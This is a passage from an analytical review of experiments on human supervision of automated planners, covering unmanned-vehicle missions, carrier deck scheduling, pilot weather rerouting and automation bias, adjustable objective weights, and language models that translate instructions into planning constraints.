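The nine collaborators did significantly better than the other 22 participants, so their results show what good supervisors can add, not what a typical one does. If the nine found 50% more targets than the obedient supervisor and the other 22 found the same number as the obedient supervisor, the average gain across all 31 would be about 15%. It could be lower, because supervisors who refuse to work with a planner can make the results worse.

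Using a single person as the baseline matters less here than in most experiments, because accepting every plan takes no judgement. A second obedient supervisor would have approved plans in much the same way, but might have labelled targets more slowly or less accurately. One person ran all 27 baseline missions, so they don't measure how much speed and accuracy vary between people. The obedient supervisor also had more chance to practise than participants who completed three missions each, which probably helped the baseline if it had any effect.

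A bigger gap is that the collaborators changed proposals and drew search areas, while the obedient supervisor did neither, so the experiment can't show which produced the gain. If it was mostly the search areas, supervisors could approve plans without studying them and spend the time saved looking at the map. A third condition, in which people drew search areas but accepted every proposal, would have settled this.

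Cummings and colleagues conclude that human management of planners is "critical", because planners can't produce accurate solutions for every combination of events. Their missions tested something narrower, since much of the supervisors' advantage probably came from making up for the planner's short horizon, which the designers knew about. A faster planner that looked further ahead might have closed part of the gap without human help. The experiment is good evidence that people can improve an ordinary search, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle an event the designers had not foreseen.

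### Rules of thumb on an aircraft carrier

Unforeseen problems are routine on an aircraft carrier's flight deck, where a broken catapult or a leaking aircraft can ruin the schedule. US Navy deck supervisors replan without software, using rules of thumb they learn on the job. *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) compares these rules with an optimising planner in a simulation.

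An integer linear program is a linear program in which variables must be whole numbers. Here, each variable is 1 if a particular aircraft starts a particular task at a particular time, and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the schedule with the lowest total

total = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ · Cᵢⱼ

where *pᵢ* is the priority of aircraft *i*, from 1 to 5, and *Cᵢⱼ* is the time at which it completes task *j*. The constraints keep tasks in the right order, prevent neighbouring catapults from launching at the same moment and set a deadline for landing any aircraft with a leak. To save time, the planner stopped searching after about half a second. Its totals were still within about 2% of the best possible, so any larger weakness in its schedules probably came from the model and not from a poor search.

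The researchers consulted more than two dozen experienced naval personnel and arrived at nine rules. One rule is to change the schedule as little as possible. Others are to share the work evenly among the catapults and to land an aircraft that is in real danger as soon as possible. A single operator then replanned the missions in two ways, either following the rules by hand or asking the program for a schedule. Each method went through 30 runs of three scenarios:

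| Scenario | Average mission time with the rules | Average mission time with the program |
|---|---|---|
| A catapult fails while 20 aircraft are launching | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 20 aircraft are landing, one with a fuel leak and one with a hydraulic fault | 55.5 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| 18 aircraft are landing, two more must launch urgently and one develops a fuel leak | 45.9 minutes | 47.2 minutes |

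Across the three scenarios, the rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the program on three, with no significant difference on the other three. This count overstates the rules' advantage, because many of the differences were small and some of the measures overlap. For example, an aircraft that taxis for longer also adds to the total time that aircraft are active, so one inefficiency can count against the program twice.

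When the catapult failed, the program and the experts' rules both divided the waiting aircraft evenly between the two that still worked. But the program's schedules kept the crew busy about a minute longer per person, because the program used average times for crew members to reach an aircraft and ignored where they actually were, which the experts' rules had come to allow for.

In the mission with urgent launches, the experts' rules put the leaking aircraft at the front of the landing queue and moved the aircraft that had been ahead of it back one place. The program changed the position of almost every aircraft but moved the leaking one up only one place. Each change caused a small delay that was not in the program's formula, and together the delays cancelled out the benefit of moving the leaking aircraft forward. The researchers had not deliberately built these delays into the simulation,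 and nobody had thought to list them, but the experts' rule of changing as little as possible protected the schedule from them.

The program did better when aircraft were only landing. It moved the aircraft with the fuel leak forward by one place, while the rules moved it forward by 11, and this helped the whole group land about a minute sooner. Because there was no major loss of safety, Ryan and colleagues suggest that deck supervisors may have more leeway than they assume. But 30 runs are too few to establish this. If a tighter schedule caused a serious accident in one mission out of ten, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing none in 30. The experts' wide margins also guard against events that the simulation leaves out.

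*Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports a clearer case of brittleness from earlier in the same project. In the simulation, a catapult shuts down whenever a crew member steps inside its warning boundary. The planner treated such a catapult as permanently lost and left it out of the new schedule. The experts' rules were based on the assumption that the crew member would soon walk away. In those tests, schedules based on the rules launched the aircraft significantly faster than the planner's did, but this advantage was gone in the 2013 results.

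The simulation may have favoured the rules. There were no published data on deck operations, so the researchers based their timings on interviews, videos and visits, and asked naval staff to check the result. The experts' beliefs about how a deck works therefore shaped both the rules and the test. If those beliefs were wrong, the simulation would probably not reveal it.

The comparison also doesn't show that an expert has to be present. The operator applied written rules, and software could follow most of them too. Ryan and colleagues propose adding the rules to the program as constraints or goals. An expert on the deck might also know when to break a rule, but the experiment didn't test that.

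### A poor route that looked clear

People can also leave a planner's mistake in place. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms with the help of a computer. Layton and colleagues describe the same experiment in the article that the first section cited on brittleness. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of flying experience. The researchers assigned ten of them at random to each of three versions of the tool:

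- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out the best altitudes and speeds, the fuel left and the arrival time.
- **Routes on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions.** The tool had all these functions, and also displayed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain as soon as the case began.

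Every pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud. The researchers designed case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, so that the automatic suggestion would be poor. Storms were scattered over a large area, and many were too tall for the aircraft to fly over. With its strictest settings, the computer chose an eastern route between two severe storms. The gap was clear on the forecast map, and the computer treated the forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas change quickly and these two could easily have grown together. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, the computer produced a safer western route.

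One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who saw one automatically.

Smith and colleagues write correctly that one of their designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the difference was four in ten pilots instead of one in ten. If the automatic suggestion made no difference, a gap at least this large between two groups of ten would appear about 30% of the time. They report no significance test for this result, although they do for several others. They also picked the case because the suggestion was bad, so 40% is not an estimate of how often pilots accept poor plans in normal flying.

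The order of the cases may also have affected the pilots' responses. The computer's suggestions in the first two cases were good, which gave pilots who had seen them some reason to trust the next one. This is realistic in one way, since automated planners in actual use also tend to be right most of the time. But pilots might have been harder to mislead if the poor suggestion had come first.

### What the pilots overlooked

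The recordings of pilots thinking aloud are better evidence than the final count, because they show how the tool's design affected what pilots looked at. Case 1 was a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, with a line of storms across its path. To draw a route around the northern end, pilots had to choose between two waypoints near the edge of the storms. They could see that one possible leg passed close to the forecast storm area, and this made them wonder what would happen if the storms moved further north than predicted.

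Six of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose a route further from the storms than the computer's, and only two chose the computer's route. Most of the pilots who received a complete route from the computer looked at it on the national map, saw that it avoided the storms and accepted it. Half of the pilots with automatic suggestions never displayed the map of airways and waypoints that would have shown them the choice. The difference in final routes was statistically significant, although all the routes were reasonable.

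In case 3, the pilots with automatic suggestions did not simply accept what they saw. Nine of the ten examined more than one general direction around the storms, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the group that could request routes. The researchers describe how several of them still ended up with the poor route:

1. They saw the computer's eastern route.
2. They sketched a western route or asked the computer for one.
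3. They checked the turbulence forecast, which showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the western route.
4. They rejected the western route for that reason alone and went back to the eastern one, without asking how it would look if the forecast was wrong.

The third step could hardly have helped the pilots. The computer had selected the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence there, so comparing routes with the same forecast would favour it again. This resembles the optimizer's curse, in which a plan is chosen partly because of errors in the estimates. To find the problem, the pilots needed to check something the computer had left out, such as how quickly the gap between the storms might close.

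One pilot in the automatic group followed this sequence exactly, then said in the interview that he would prefer the western route. The only pilot in the sketching group to choose the eastern route said the same. He had planned one leg at a time, choosing each waypoint to avoid the nearest storm, and had never compared the two routes as a whole. Both men could recognise the better route once they considered the whole flight, so a lack of knowledge about storms doesn't explain their choices.

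### Is this automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The pilots in case 3 seem to fit this definition, but Smith and colleagues object to explaining the result as "overreliance". They call such terms shallow labels that give little insight into how a tool affects its user's thinking.

The results partly support their objection. If over-reliance on the computer were the whole explanation, pilots with automatic suggestions should have explored fewer alternatives. They did in case 1, where none of them looked at a second general direction, compared with four of the pilots who sketched. But in case 3 they explored the most. Telling these pilots to consider more alternatives would have been poor advice, because most of them already had.

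However, the objection doesn't rule out bias. The pilots rejected the western route because of one fault and accepted the eastern one without looking for its faults. This is a form of automation bias if they were less critical of the eastern route because the computer suggested it. They might also have been less critical of it because they saw it first. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell some pilots that a colleague suggested the eastern route, or show the western route first.

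A warning about the computer's limits might help if pilots trust it too much, but if they overlook the uncertainty in the forecast, a better remedy is a display that draws attention to it. Smith and colleagues favour changes to the display, including showing several alternatives at once, though they caution that users might then consider only those.

Acceptance rates alone can't measure automation bias. In case 2 of the same experiment, all ten pilots with automatic suggestions chose the same direction as the computer, which was the better one. A supervisor who approves 95% of a planner's proposals may be careless, or the planner may be right 95% of the time. Researchers have to know which plans were bad and compare how supervisors treat bad plans and good ones.

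Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, asked whether brittle suggestions would harm decisions in military planning as they had in the flight-planning study. Weasel is a program that helps intelligence analysts list the ways an enemy might position its forces. Its suggestions depend on assumptions, for example that the enemy will cover every route troops could use to advance. If the enemy leaves one route open, its actual arrangement may be missing from the list, and an analyst who only compares the listed options would not consider it.

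The program displays some of these assumptions as checkboxes, so an analyst who doubts one can clear it and see which new possibilities appear. This lets the analyst question the model as well as its answer, which the pilots in case 3 needed to do but mostly did not. But it works only for assumptions that the designers thought to list.

Hayes and colleagues also asked whether brittle suggestions would do less harm if people first worked out some solutions themselves. They read the flight-planning study as a sign that this helps, but the evidence from case 3 is thin. Pilots who had to request a route could study the weather before seeing the computer's answer, yet three of them chose the poor route, compared with four in the automatic group.

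People also make mistakes when they plan without a computer's help. Hayes and colleagues watched experienced analysts plan without Weasel and found that they sometimes overlooked relevant enemy plans. The analysts had trouble keeping all the constraints in mind while going through the options, and some held on to an assumption after the situation had changed, much as the pilots got stuck on the computer's ideas.

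### When people do worse without a suggestion

Case 2 of the flight-planning experiment shows a drawback of leaving the search to people. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, pilots could pass north or south of a line of storms. The distances were almost equal, and the southern storm looked smaller on the map. But the northern route was faster because it had tailwinds, while the southern route had headwinds.

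| Version of the tool | Pilots on the slower southern route in case 2 | Pilots on the poor eastern route in case 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Routes on request | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestions | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind map, so they didn't know about the headwinds. All the pilots could open the map, but nothing in the tool made them look at it, whereas the computer automatically included wind in its fuel calculations.

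Sketching also caused trouble in case 3. One pilot went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the better western route required. Others made as many as six attempts before settling on a route, which could be a serious problem for a crew with little time. Smith and colleagues cite these results as evidence against the idea that giving people more of the work will keep them alert enough to avoid bad plans. The pilots who sketched were as involved as they could be, and one of them still chose the poor eastern route on his own.

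Which version is better depends on how often the computer's suggestion is bad and how much harm a bad one does. In case 2, sketching cost an average of 3.2 minutes per flight, since four pilots in ten lost eight minutes each. In case 3, automatic suggestions raised the share of pilots on the poor route by 30 percentage points. Suppose that a share *q* of all flights is like case 3 and the rest are like case 2, and that taking the poor route is as bad as a delay of *D* minutes. Automatic suggestions are then better on average if

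0.3 · D · q < 3.2 · (1 − q)

If the poor route is as bad as a 100-minute delay, automatic suggestions are better as long as fewer than about 10% of flights are like case 3. If it is as bad as a 1,000-minute delay, the limit is about 1%. These figures are very rough because each group had only ten pilots, but they show why the same tool could suit an airline that mainly wants to save fuel but not one that flies through dangerous weather every week.

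The calculation assumes that everyone agrees which route is worse, but the pilots in case 4 disagreed. An isolated storm lay near Dallas on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The northern route used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was moving slowly towards it, and pilots normally prefer to pass a storm on the upwind side. Across all three versions, 17 pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. Some who went south knew it would take more fuel and thought the extra safety was worth it. A supervisor who replaced the computer's northern route with a southern one would be giving safety more weight than the designers had, not correcting a mistake in the forecast or the search.

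## Letting supervisors change the planner's goals

A pilot who gives safety more weight than the planner's designers did can correct the planner's routes one at a time. Changing the planner's weight on safety once would be quicker, because every later route would reflect it. Clare and colleagues added controls of this kind to OPS-USERS, the MIT simulation with four unmanned vehicles, and tested them under both stable and changing orders.

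### How a weight redirects the planner

The new version of the planner scored plans on five quantities, and the supervisor selected the ones that mattered at the time:

- Area coverage: the vehicles explore unsearched ground that the planner picks. They ignore search areas the supervisor has drawn and stop actively tracking known targets.
- Search tasks: the vehicles search the areas the supervisor has drawn.
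- Target tracking: the plan scores higher the more of the known targets it assigns to a vehicle.
- Hostile destruction: the armed aircraft attacks hostile targets that another vehicle is tracking.
- Fuel efficiency: the vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often.

A quantity had a weight of 1.0 when selected and 0.05 when unselected. The weight for hostile destruction instead dropped to 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission.

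Suppose plan S covers 60% of the area and tracks 40% of the targets, while plan T covers 30% and tracks all of them. With only area coverage selected, S scores 0.60 · 1.0 + 0.40 · 0.05 = 0.62. The same sum for each plan and each choice of goals gives:

| Selected goals | Score of plan S | Score of plan T | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage only | 0.62 | 0.35 | S |
| Target tracking only | 0.43 | 1.015 | T |
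| Both | 1.00 | 1.30 | T |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.065 | T |

When a supervisor selects both goals, the planner picks the plan that is best for tracking, not the compromise the supervisor might expect. The two plans differ by 60 percentage points in tracking and only 30 in coverage, so tracking decides the result when the weights are equal. This may explain why, in Clare's thesis, three of the 20 people who could select goals said that the planner seemed to favour some goals over others, although they knew the weights were the same.

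Plan S wins only if the weight on coverage is more than twice the weight on tracking. The controls allowed only ratios of 20 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 20. Someone who thought coverage three times as important as tracking would have to leave tracking unselected, which sets the ratio at 20 to 1. The planner would then choose a plan that covers 65% of the area and tracks nothing, because that plan scores 0.65 and plan S scores 0.62. At 3 to 1, plan S would win by 0.73 to 0.65.

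Clare and colleagues used an on-off choice because a slider's initial position could have influenced the weights that supervisors chose. People who adjust a number from a starting value often adjust it too little. Clare settled on 1.0 and 0.05 after pilot tests because those values made the vehicles behave in ways that people found intuitive.

### The experiment with adjustable goals

Thirty people took part, most of them students, with an average age of 21. Only one had military experience. Ten used the original planner with its fixed formula, ten could select one of the five goals at a time, and ten could select any combination. Everyone completed two twenty-minute missions, and the researchers varied which came first.

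In one mission, the orders throughout were to track every target found and destroy every hostile one. In the other, described in the first section, the orders changed during the mission. At minute five, the first priority was to search the southeast and southwest of the map, and the second was to track targets.

Neither set of controls could express all the orders exactly. The orders at minute ten ranked tracking, fuel and attacks, but people in the combination group could only select all three, not rank them. People in the one-goal group had to pick one goal and neglect the others, even under the stable orders, which contained two goals.

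The groups achieved these averages:

| Measure and type of orders | Fixed goals | One goal | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched, stable | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Area searched, changing | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found, stable | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time targets were tracked, stable | 89.5% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Time targets were tracked, changing | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
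| Utilisation, stable | 40.1% | 42.8% | 38.5% |
| Utilisation, changing | 44.9% | 45.8% | 40.8% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, including those in the number of hostile targets destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The largest gap appeared under stable orders, where the fixed-goals group found 72% of the targets, compared with 84% and 87% in the other groups. Under changing orders, all three groups found about 90%. If fixed weights were harmful because supervisors could not adjust them to match the orders, the gap should have been wider when the orders changed.

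The fixed-goals group found more targets under changing orders, even though the planner's formula stayed the same. One possible reason is that the new orders told people where to search or reminded them of their goals. Clare also mentions that the targets were in different places in the two missions and might have been easier to find in one of them. People with a fixed planner coped better with changing orders than a simple account of brittleness would suggest. They could still draw search areas, change priorities and ask the planner to fit in particular tasks.

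### A missing comparison

A software fault removed the comparison where adjustable goals had the most obvious advantage. For the first ten minutes of the changing mission, the orders forbade attacks. The other groups could leave attacks unselected, but the fixed planner kept scheduling them and sending requests for permission. To refuse a request, the supervisor had to press a button that also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown.

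All ten people in the fixed-goals group pressed the refusal button at least once, and nine pressed it at least twice. The other two groups pressed it once in total. When the orders later called for attacks, many in the fixed-goals group had not restored the labels, so Clare left this group out of the comparison of attacks in the changing mission. The results don't show how well the fixed planner would have handled the switch from forbidding attacks to requiring them with a better refusal button.

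The fault may have affected other results as well. At about minute four of the changing mission, people with fixed goals averaged 21.8 seconds to answer a chat question, while people in the other groups averaged about nine. Clare and colleagues interpret faster answers as a sign of spare mental capacity. But at that stage only the fixed-goals group was regularly receiving requests for forbidden attacks, and handling those requests could have delayed their answers.

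The combination group also answered a later question faster, taking an average of 6.2 seconds compared with 11.5 for the fixed-goals group. The other two response times in that mission did not differ significantly, nor did any in the stable mission. Utilisation did not differ significantly either, so the evidence that adjustable goals reduced workload is weak. However, the extra controls did not noticeably increase workload.

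### Awareness and confidence

People who could combine goals had better situation awareness on some measures. Under changing orders, they answered 95% of the chat questions correctly, compared with 85% in the one-goal group and 70% in the fixed-goals group. But each person was asked only two questions in that mission, so 95% and 70% represent 19 and 14 correct answers out of 20.

The other measure was whether people correctly relabelled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. Under changing orders, the combination group did this for 90% of the unknown targets they had found, the one-goal group for 77% and the fixed-goals group for 47%. The refusal button may have contributed to this gap, because it could undo a correct change from unknown to hostile. It does not explain the whole gap, since the fixed-goals group also did worse (40%, compared with 62.5% and 65%) under stable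 orders, which allowed attacks from the start.

Clare and colleagues suggest that choosing goals kept people more engaged with the mission. This is plausible because a supervisor who must match the selected goals to the orders has a reason to keep the orders in mind. The experiment did not test that explanation separately.

The combination group also rated its own performance and confidence higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average confidence was 3.7 under stable orders and 3.2 under changing orders. The fixed-goals group averaged 2.6 in both missions. Satisfaction with the planner's plans did not differ significantly. One person in the combination group still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

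Clare counted about 36 statistical tests in the experiment. With the usual 5% threshold, about two of them would appear significant by chance even if nothing had a real effect. If he had applied a strict correction for this, the differences in situation awareness would no longer have been significant, but the combination group's higher self-ratings still would have been. A correction this strict can hide real effects, especially in small groups. The awareness results are too weak to establish whether the groups really differed, but they are a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people and more questions.

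### Only one goal at a time

People in the one-goal group changed the planner's goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 in the combination group. They made at least one change in two-thirds of their visits to the schedule comparison tool, compared with about a third for the combination group. Anyone in the one-goal group who wanted both tracking and attacks had to keep switching between them. Four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

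Three people in this group, and nobody in the others, also broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target while the orders still forbade it. If the type of control had made no difference, there would have been about a 3% chance of all three violations falling in this group. Clare and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was poor training, inexperience or the design. The frequent switching may have contributed, because each change was another chance to select attacks by mistake. But the supervisor still had to approve the launch, and the people with fixed goals refused repeated requests for forbidden attacks.

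Restricting supervisors to one goal may have helped when they were told to put searching for new targets first. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when that was the priority, the one-goal group found an average of seven of the ten targets, and each of the other groups found about six. Clare and colleagues think that a single goal kept the plans focused. People in the combination group could have set the same weights by selecting only area coverage, so the difference, if real, came from how people used the controls. A designer could perhaps get the same benefit by letting supervisors combine goals but asking them which comes first.

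### Better weights or better supervision

Clare and colleagues leave open whether people just chose better weights than the designers had, or achieved something that software could not have achieved alone. The experiment can't show which, partly because the groups differed in more than control over the weights. The fixed planner used the original formula, while the adjustable planner used five quantities that closely matched the researchers' performance measures. The new quantities could have produced any advantage even if nobody had adjusted the weights.

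Two more groups would have helped, one using the new formula with weights the designers had fixed and one in which software changed the weights at minutes five, ten and fifteen. If the automatic changes had worked as well as the supervisors' changes, the supervisors would have added little beyond passing on the orders. Designers can schedule these changes in an experiment because they know the orders in advance. In a real mission they usually don't, so someone or something still has to interpret each order when it arrives.

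Clare also looked for habits associated with good results among the 20 people who could change goals. Those who made more changes in total searched more of the map, but those who made more changes per visit to the comparison tool searched less. A person who makes more changes overall without making more per visit must open the tool more often. Frequent, short reviews could therefore explain the pattern just as well as the goal changes.

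Clare describes an earlier study by Bruni and Cummings that had a similar outcome. People matched missiles with targets, either mostly by hand or with a search program whose criteria they could choose and rank. The program greatly reduced the number of steps they needed, but performance did not differ significantly between the two methods. The task did not require decisions within seconds, so the study gives little indication of how much such a tool would help in a fast mission.

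### When the supervisor has other goals

Letting supervisors adjust the weights can also lead to plans that score worse by the criteria in their orders. Clare and colleagues summarise an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft. In some versions of the tool, they could adjust the weights on five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of available missiles used. The instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise mission time.

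The best plans by those two criteria came from a version without adjustable weights. In interviews afterwards, people confirmed that they had also considered other factors and set their own limits on risk. Suppose one plan hits targets worth 100 points in 40 minutes with a 20% chance of losing an aircraft, and another hits targets worth 95 points in 42 minutes with a 5% chance. Many people would choose the second, even though the first is better according to the instructions.

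Whether this is a failure depends on why the instructions left out risk. The participants were overruling a legitimate decision if the commander had considered the risk and accepted it, but they were correcting an incomplete order if the commander had forgotten it. The researchers could have separated the two cases by asking participants for their goals before planning began, then scoring each plan by those goals as well as the official ones.

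The participants still gave their highest ratings to the version that let them control the weights most, and they trusted its solutions more. Clare and colleagues' combination group also felt more confident but did not perform significantly better. So people's preference for adjustable goals is poor evidence that such goals produce better plans. The preference could still matter indirectly, because supervisors who trust a planner too little may ignore it, as some did in the 2010 experiment.

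Designers can also build trust without letting supervisors change the planner's weights. Thomer (2007), in *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*, designed displays and controls to help people judge how much to trust a program that routes military aircraft. In a test with participants, the design significantly affected trust and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans. Thomer also found that people needed more information about how the program worked before they could judge it properly.

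### What weights cannot express

Adjusting the weights does not help when the formula leaves out a factor, such as the ice in the storm-route example. A weighted sum can also miss a plan that the supervisor wants even when it measures everything relevant. Add a plan U to the earlier example:

| Plan | Area covered | Targets tracked |
|---|---|---|
| S | 60% | 40% |
| U | 42% | 65% |
| T | 30% | 100% |

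If the orders require at least 40% coverage and at least 60% tracking, only U is acceptable. But U beats S only if the ratio of the tracking weight to the coverage weight is above 0.72, and it beats T only if that ratio is below about 0.34, so no pair of weights will make the planner choose U. A supervisor could keep adjusting the weights and only see the planner switch between S and T. Entering the two requirements as constraints would immediately rule out both S and T.

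People may not think in weights. Clare and colleagues cite Hanson and colleagues, who observed people planning routes for unmanned aircraft and found that they thought more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical optimisation. A supervisor knows that the boat must not lose sight of a target, but probably doesn't know whether this means a weight of 0.6 or 0.9.

### From plain language to weights and constraints

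In the mission with changing orders, the planner could not use the text messages that announced the new orders. Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, could now translate such messages into a form a planner can use, most simply a set of weights.

Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, do this for a robot that moves among people indoors. They argue that numerical weights are hard for users to specify or interpret, and replace them with a sequence of translations:

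1. A model that can process images describes the scene, including the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether people are present.
2. A language model turns a user's remark, such as a request to keep more distance, into a rule for a particular situation. It stores the rule in ordinary language, so the user can read and edit it.
3. Another language model combines the stored rules with the description of the scene and produces weights for goals such as speed, efficiency and distance from people.
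4. A separate controller, trained in advance to work with many different weights, steers the robot.

The language models don't steer the robot, because they are too slow and sometimes produce plausible but physically impossible instructions. Reaching the destination and avoiding collisions remain fixed requirements that a user's remark cannot override. Sethuraman and colleagues report that the system captured users' intentions reliably and produced consistent weights. But the output is still a weighted sum, so it has the same limits as weights set by hand.

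Other systems translate instructions into constraints. *PLUTO* (2026) does this when planning how one spacecraft approaches another. The operator's words can add a new mathematical constraint to the problem, whereas earlier tools only let the operator choose among settings the designers had prepared. *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026) likewise turns written mission requirements into constraints and working code. Such a tool could represent the requirement that only plan U satisfies. It could also exclude areas nobody had thought to mark in advance, such as patches of ice, but only if the planner has data on where they are.

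### How often the translation is wrong

A translation can fail visibly, when the program does not run, or silently, when it runs but solves the wrong problem. Silent failures are more dangerous for a supervisor because the planner will produce a plan that scores very well on a goal nobody set.

Published tests suggest that silent failures are common. *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026) describes a language model that writes optimisation problems from descriptions in ordinary language, after additional training on only 3,000 examples. It produced a mathematical model in 91% of cases, but just 26% matched the intended meaning. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested their own system on two existing collections of optimisation problems written in words, NLP4LP-hard and BWOR20, and compared its answers with reference answers:

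| Test | Translations that ran | Translations with the right meaning or answer |
|---|---|---|
| *EvoOpt-LLM* | 65.9% | 26.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, NLP4LP-hard | 93.2% | 59.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, BWOR20 | 100% | 80.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the problems and scoring differ. But in each test, a substantial share of the translations ran but were wrong, and checking only that the program runs would have missed these errors. The best system Chen and colleagues tested on NLP4LP-hard, an older one called OptiMUS, still gave the wrong answer in about three out of ten cases.

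The type of change matters too. *OPT-Engine* (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems with altered objectives or extra constraints. Altered objectives and more difficult wording hardly affected its accuracy, but adding even mathematically simple constraints consistently lowered it across problem types. This is a problem for supervisors, who need to add constraints when changing the weights is not enough. Later models may make fewer such mistakes.

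### Many changes in a row

Supervisors also give a series of instructions, and each has to fit the earlier ones. A system that handles 95% of instructions correctly will get through 13 in a row without a mistake only about half the time.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 15 planning problems, including staff rosters, delivery routes and production schedules. Each began with one request, followed by 12 changes in ordinary language. Their system keeps the existing optimisation program and edits only the parts that a change affects. If a user asks to keep an earlier decision, such as which van serves a customer, the system looks up the decision and enforces it. The system tests the edited program and returns to the previous version if the test fails.

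Each system earned credit for valid plans only until its first rejected answer. Chen and colleagues' system scored 100%. A more general language-model agent, which also kept its code and latest plan between requests, scored 51.3% on problems with one objective and 11.5% on problems with several.

The gap exaggerates the difference in planning ability. In seven single-objective sequences, the general agent first failed by leaving out a required field for its reasoning, and only one of those seven answers also contained an unworkable plan. When the researchers ignored missing fields and scored only the plans, the agent's average quality on single-objective problems rose from 0.50 to 0.76, compared with 0.95 for their own system. On problems with several objectives, it rose from 0.04 to only 0.19, compared with 0.88.

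Chen and colleagues also designed the test on which their system scored perfectly, and the main result used just one set of generated programs for each sequence. On NLP4LP-hard, the system scored only 59.3%. The system's design still suggests a sensible precaution, which is to leave anything an instruction doesn't mention unchanged.

### What the instruction leaves out

Even a perfect translation of a supervisor's words can miss what the supervisor meant if the wording is ambiguous. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested how well leading language models translate goals for video game testing into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The models were often correct, and the failures came partly from the models' mistakes and partly from ambiguous wording.

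Mission commands also tend to leave out much of what a planner needs. "Inspect the other spacecraft" does not give a distance, a direction or a fuel limit, which experienced staff would normally fill in. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) has the language model record only what the operator specified and mark the rest as open. The system then makes the missing decisions and checks that the spacecraft can physically follow the path. A supervisor who can see the open items can at least tell which parts of a plan come from the order and which from the software.

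A supervisor can also communicate a goal by correcting the finished plan, but corrections are ambiguous too. *TACIT* (2026) points out that different constraints or objectives can often explain the same correction. If a supervisor moves the boat's route out of a strait, the reason could be enemy activity, heavy shipping or a wish to search somewhere else. A system that inferred the rule "never enter the strait" would keep avoiding it after the ships had gone. Asking the supervisor for the reason would prevent this but take more time.

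Checking translations also takes time. Suppose a language model mistranslates one instruction in ten and a supervisor gives 12 in a mission, about as many as the changes people made when they could combine goals. The chance of at least one mistranslation is 72%. If the supervisor spends ten seconds checking each translation, the checks take two minutes and add ten percentage points to utilisation in a twenty-minute mission. Selecting "target tracking" from a list needs no such check, so a designer might keep simple controls for common goals and use language for instructions those controls don't cover.

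## Other designs for sharing the planning

Besides changing a planner's objective with new weights or instructions, supervisors in some designs can control how often it interrupts them, which part of a problem it works on and which plans it may return. In other designs, the person makes the plan and the software checks it for mistakes, or the software displays the reasons for its plan so that the person can check them.

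### Setting the rate of prompts

In the 2010 OPS-USERS experiment, frequent prompts to review plans made missions go worse, and many supervisors ignored the prompts. For a later experiment, Clare and colleagues added a dial to the screen to protect the supervisor's time. The supervisor could set the time between "replan" alerts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the alerts off. The dial did not change how the planner made its plans, so it could not correct a wrong forecast or an outdated formula.

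Each of the 29 participants supervised three 15-minute missions, one with the dial starting at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions. Those who used it made an average of 2.4 changes per mission, so the dial took little attention.

The starting value had a lasting influence. When the dial started at 30 or 45 seconds, the median setting over the mission was the starting value. When it started at 120 seconds, the median was 93. Clare and colleagues had avoided sliders for the planner's weights because they expected this kind of effect.

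Supervisors opened the comparison tool about equally often whatever the starting value, and their utilisation did not differ significantly. In the 2010 experiment, where the prompt rate was fixed, more frequent prompts had meant more work. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial helped people keep their workload steady. This is plausible, but the new experiment had no group with fixed prompts, so the conclusion depends on comparing two experiments with missions of different lengths.

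The dial did not improve performance overall. Supervisors found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds. This is hard to explain, because they reviewed plans about as often as in the other missions, and the settings they chose did not correlate significantly with their results. The early alerts may have distracted them even when they did not respond. A designer who adds such a dial still has to choose a sensible starting value.

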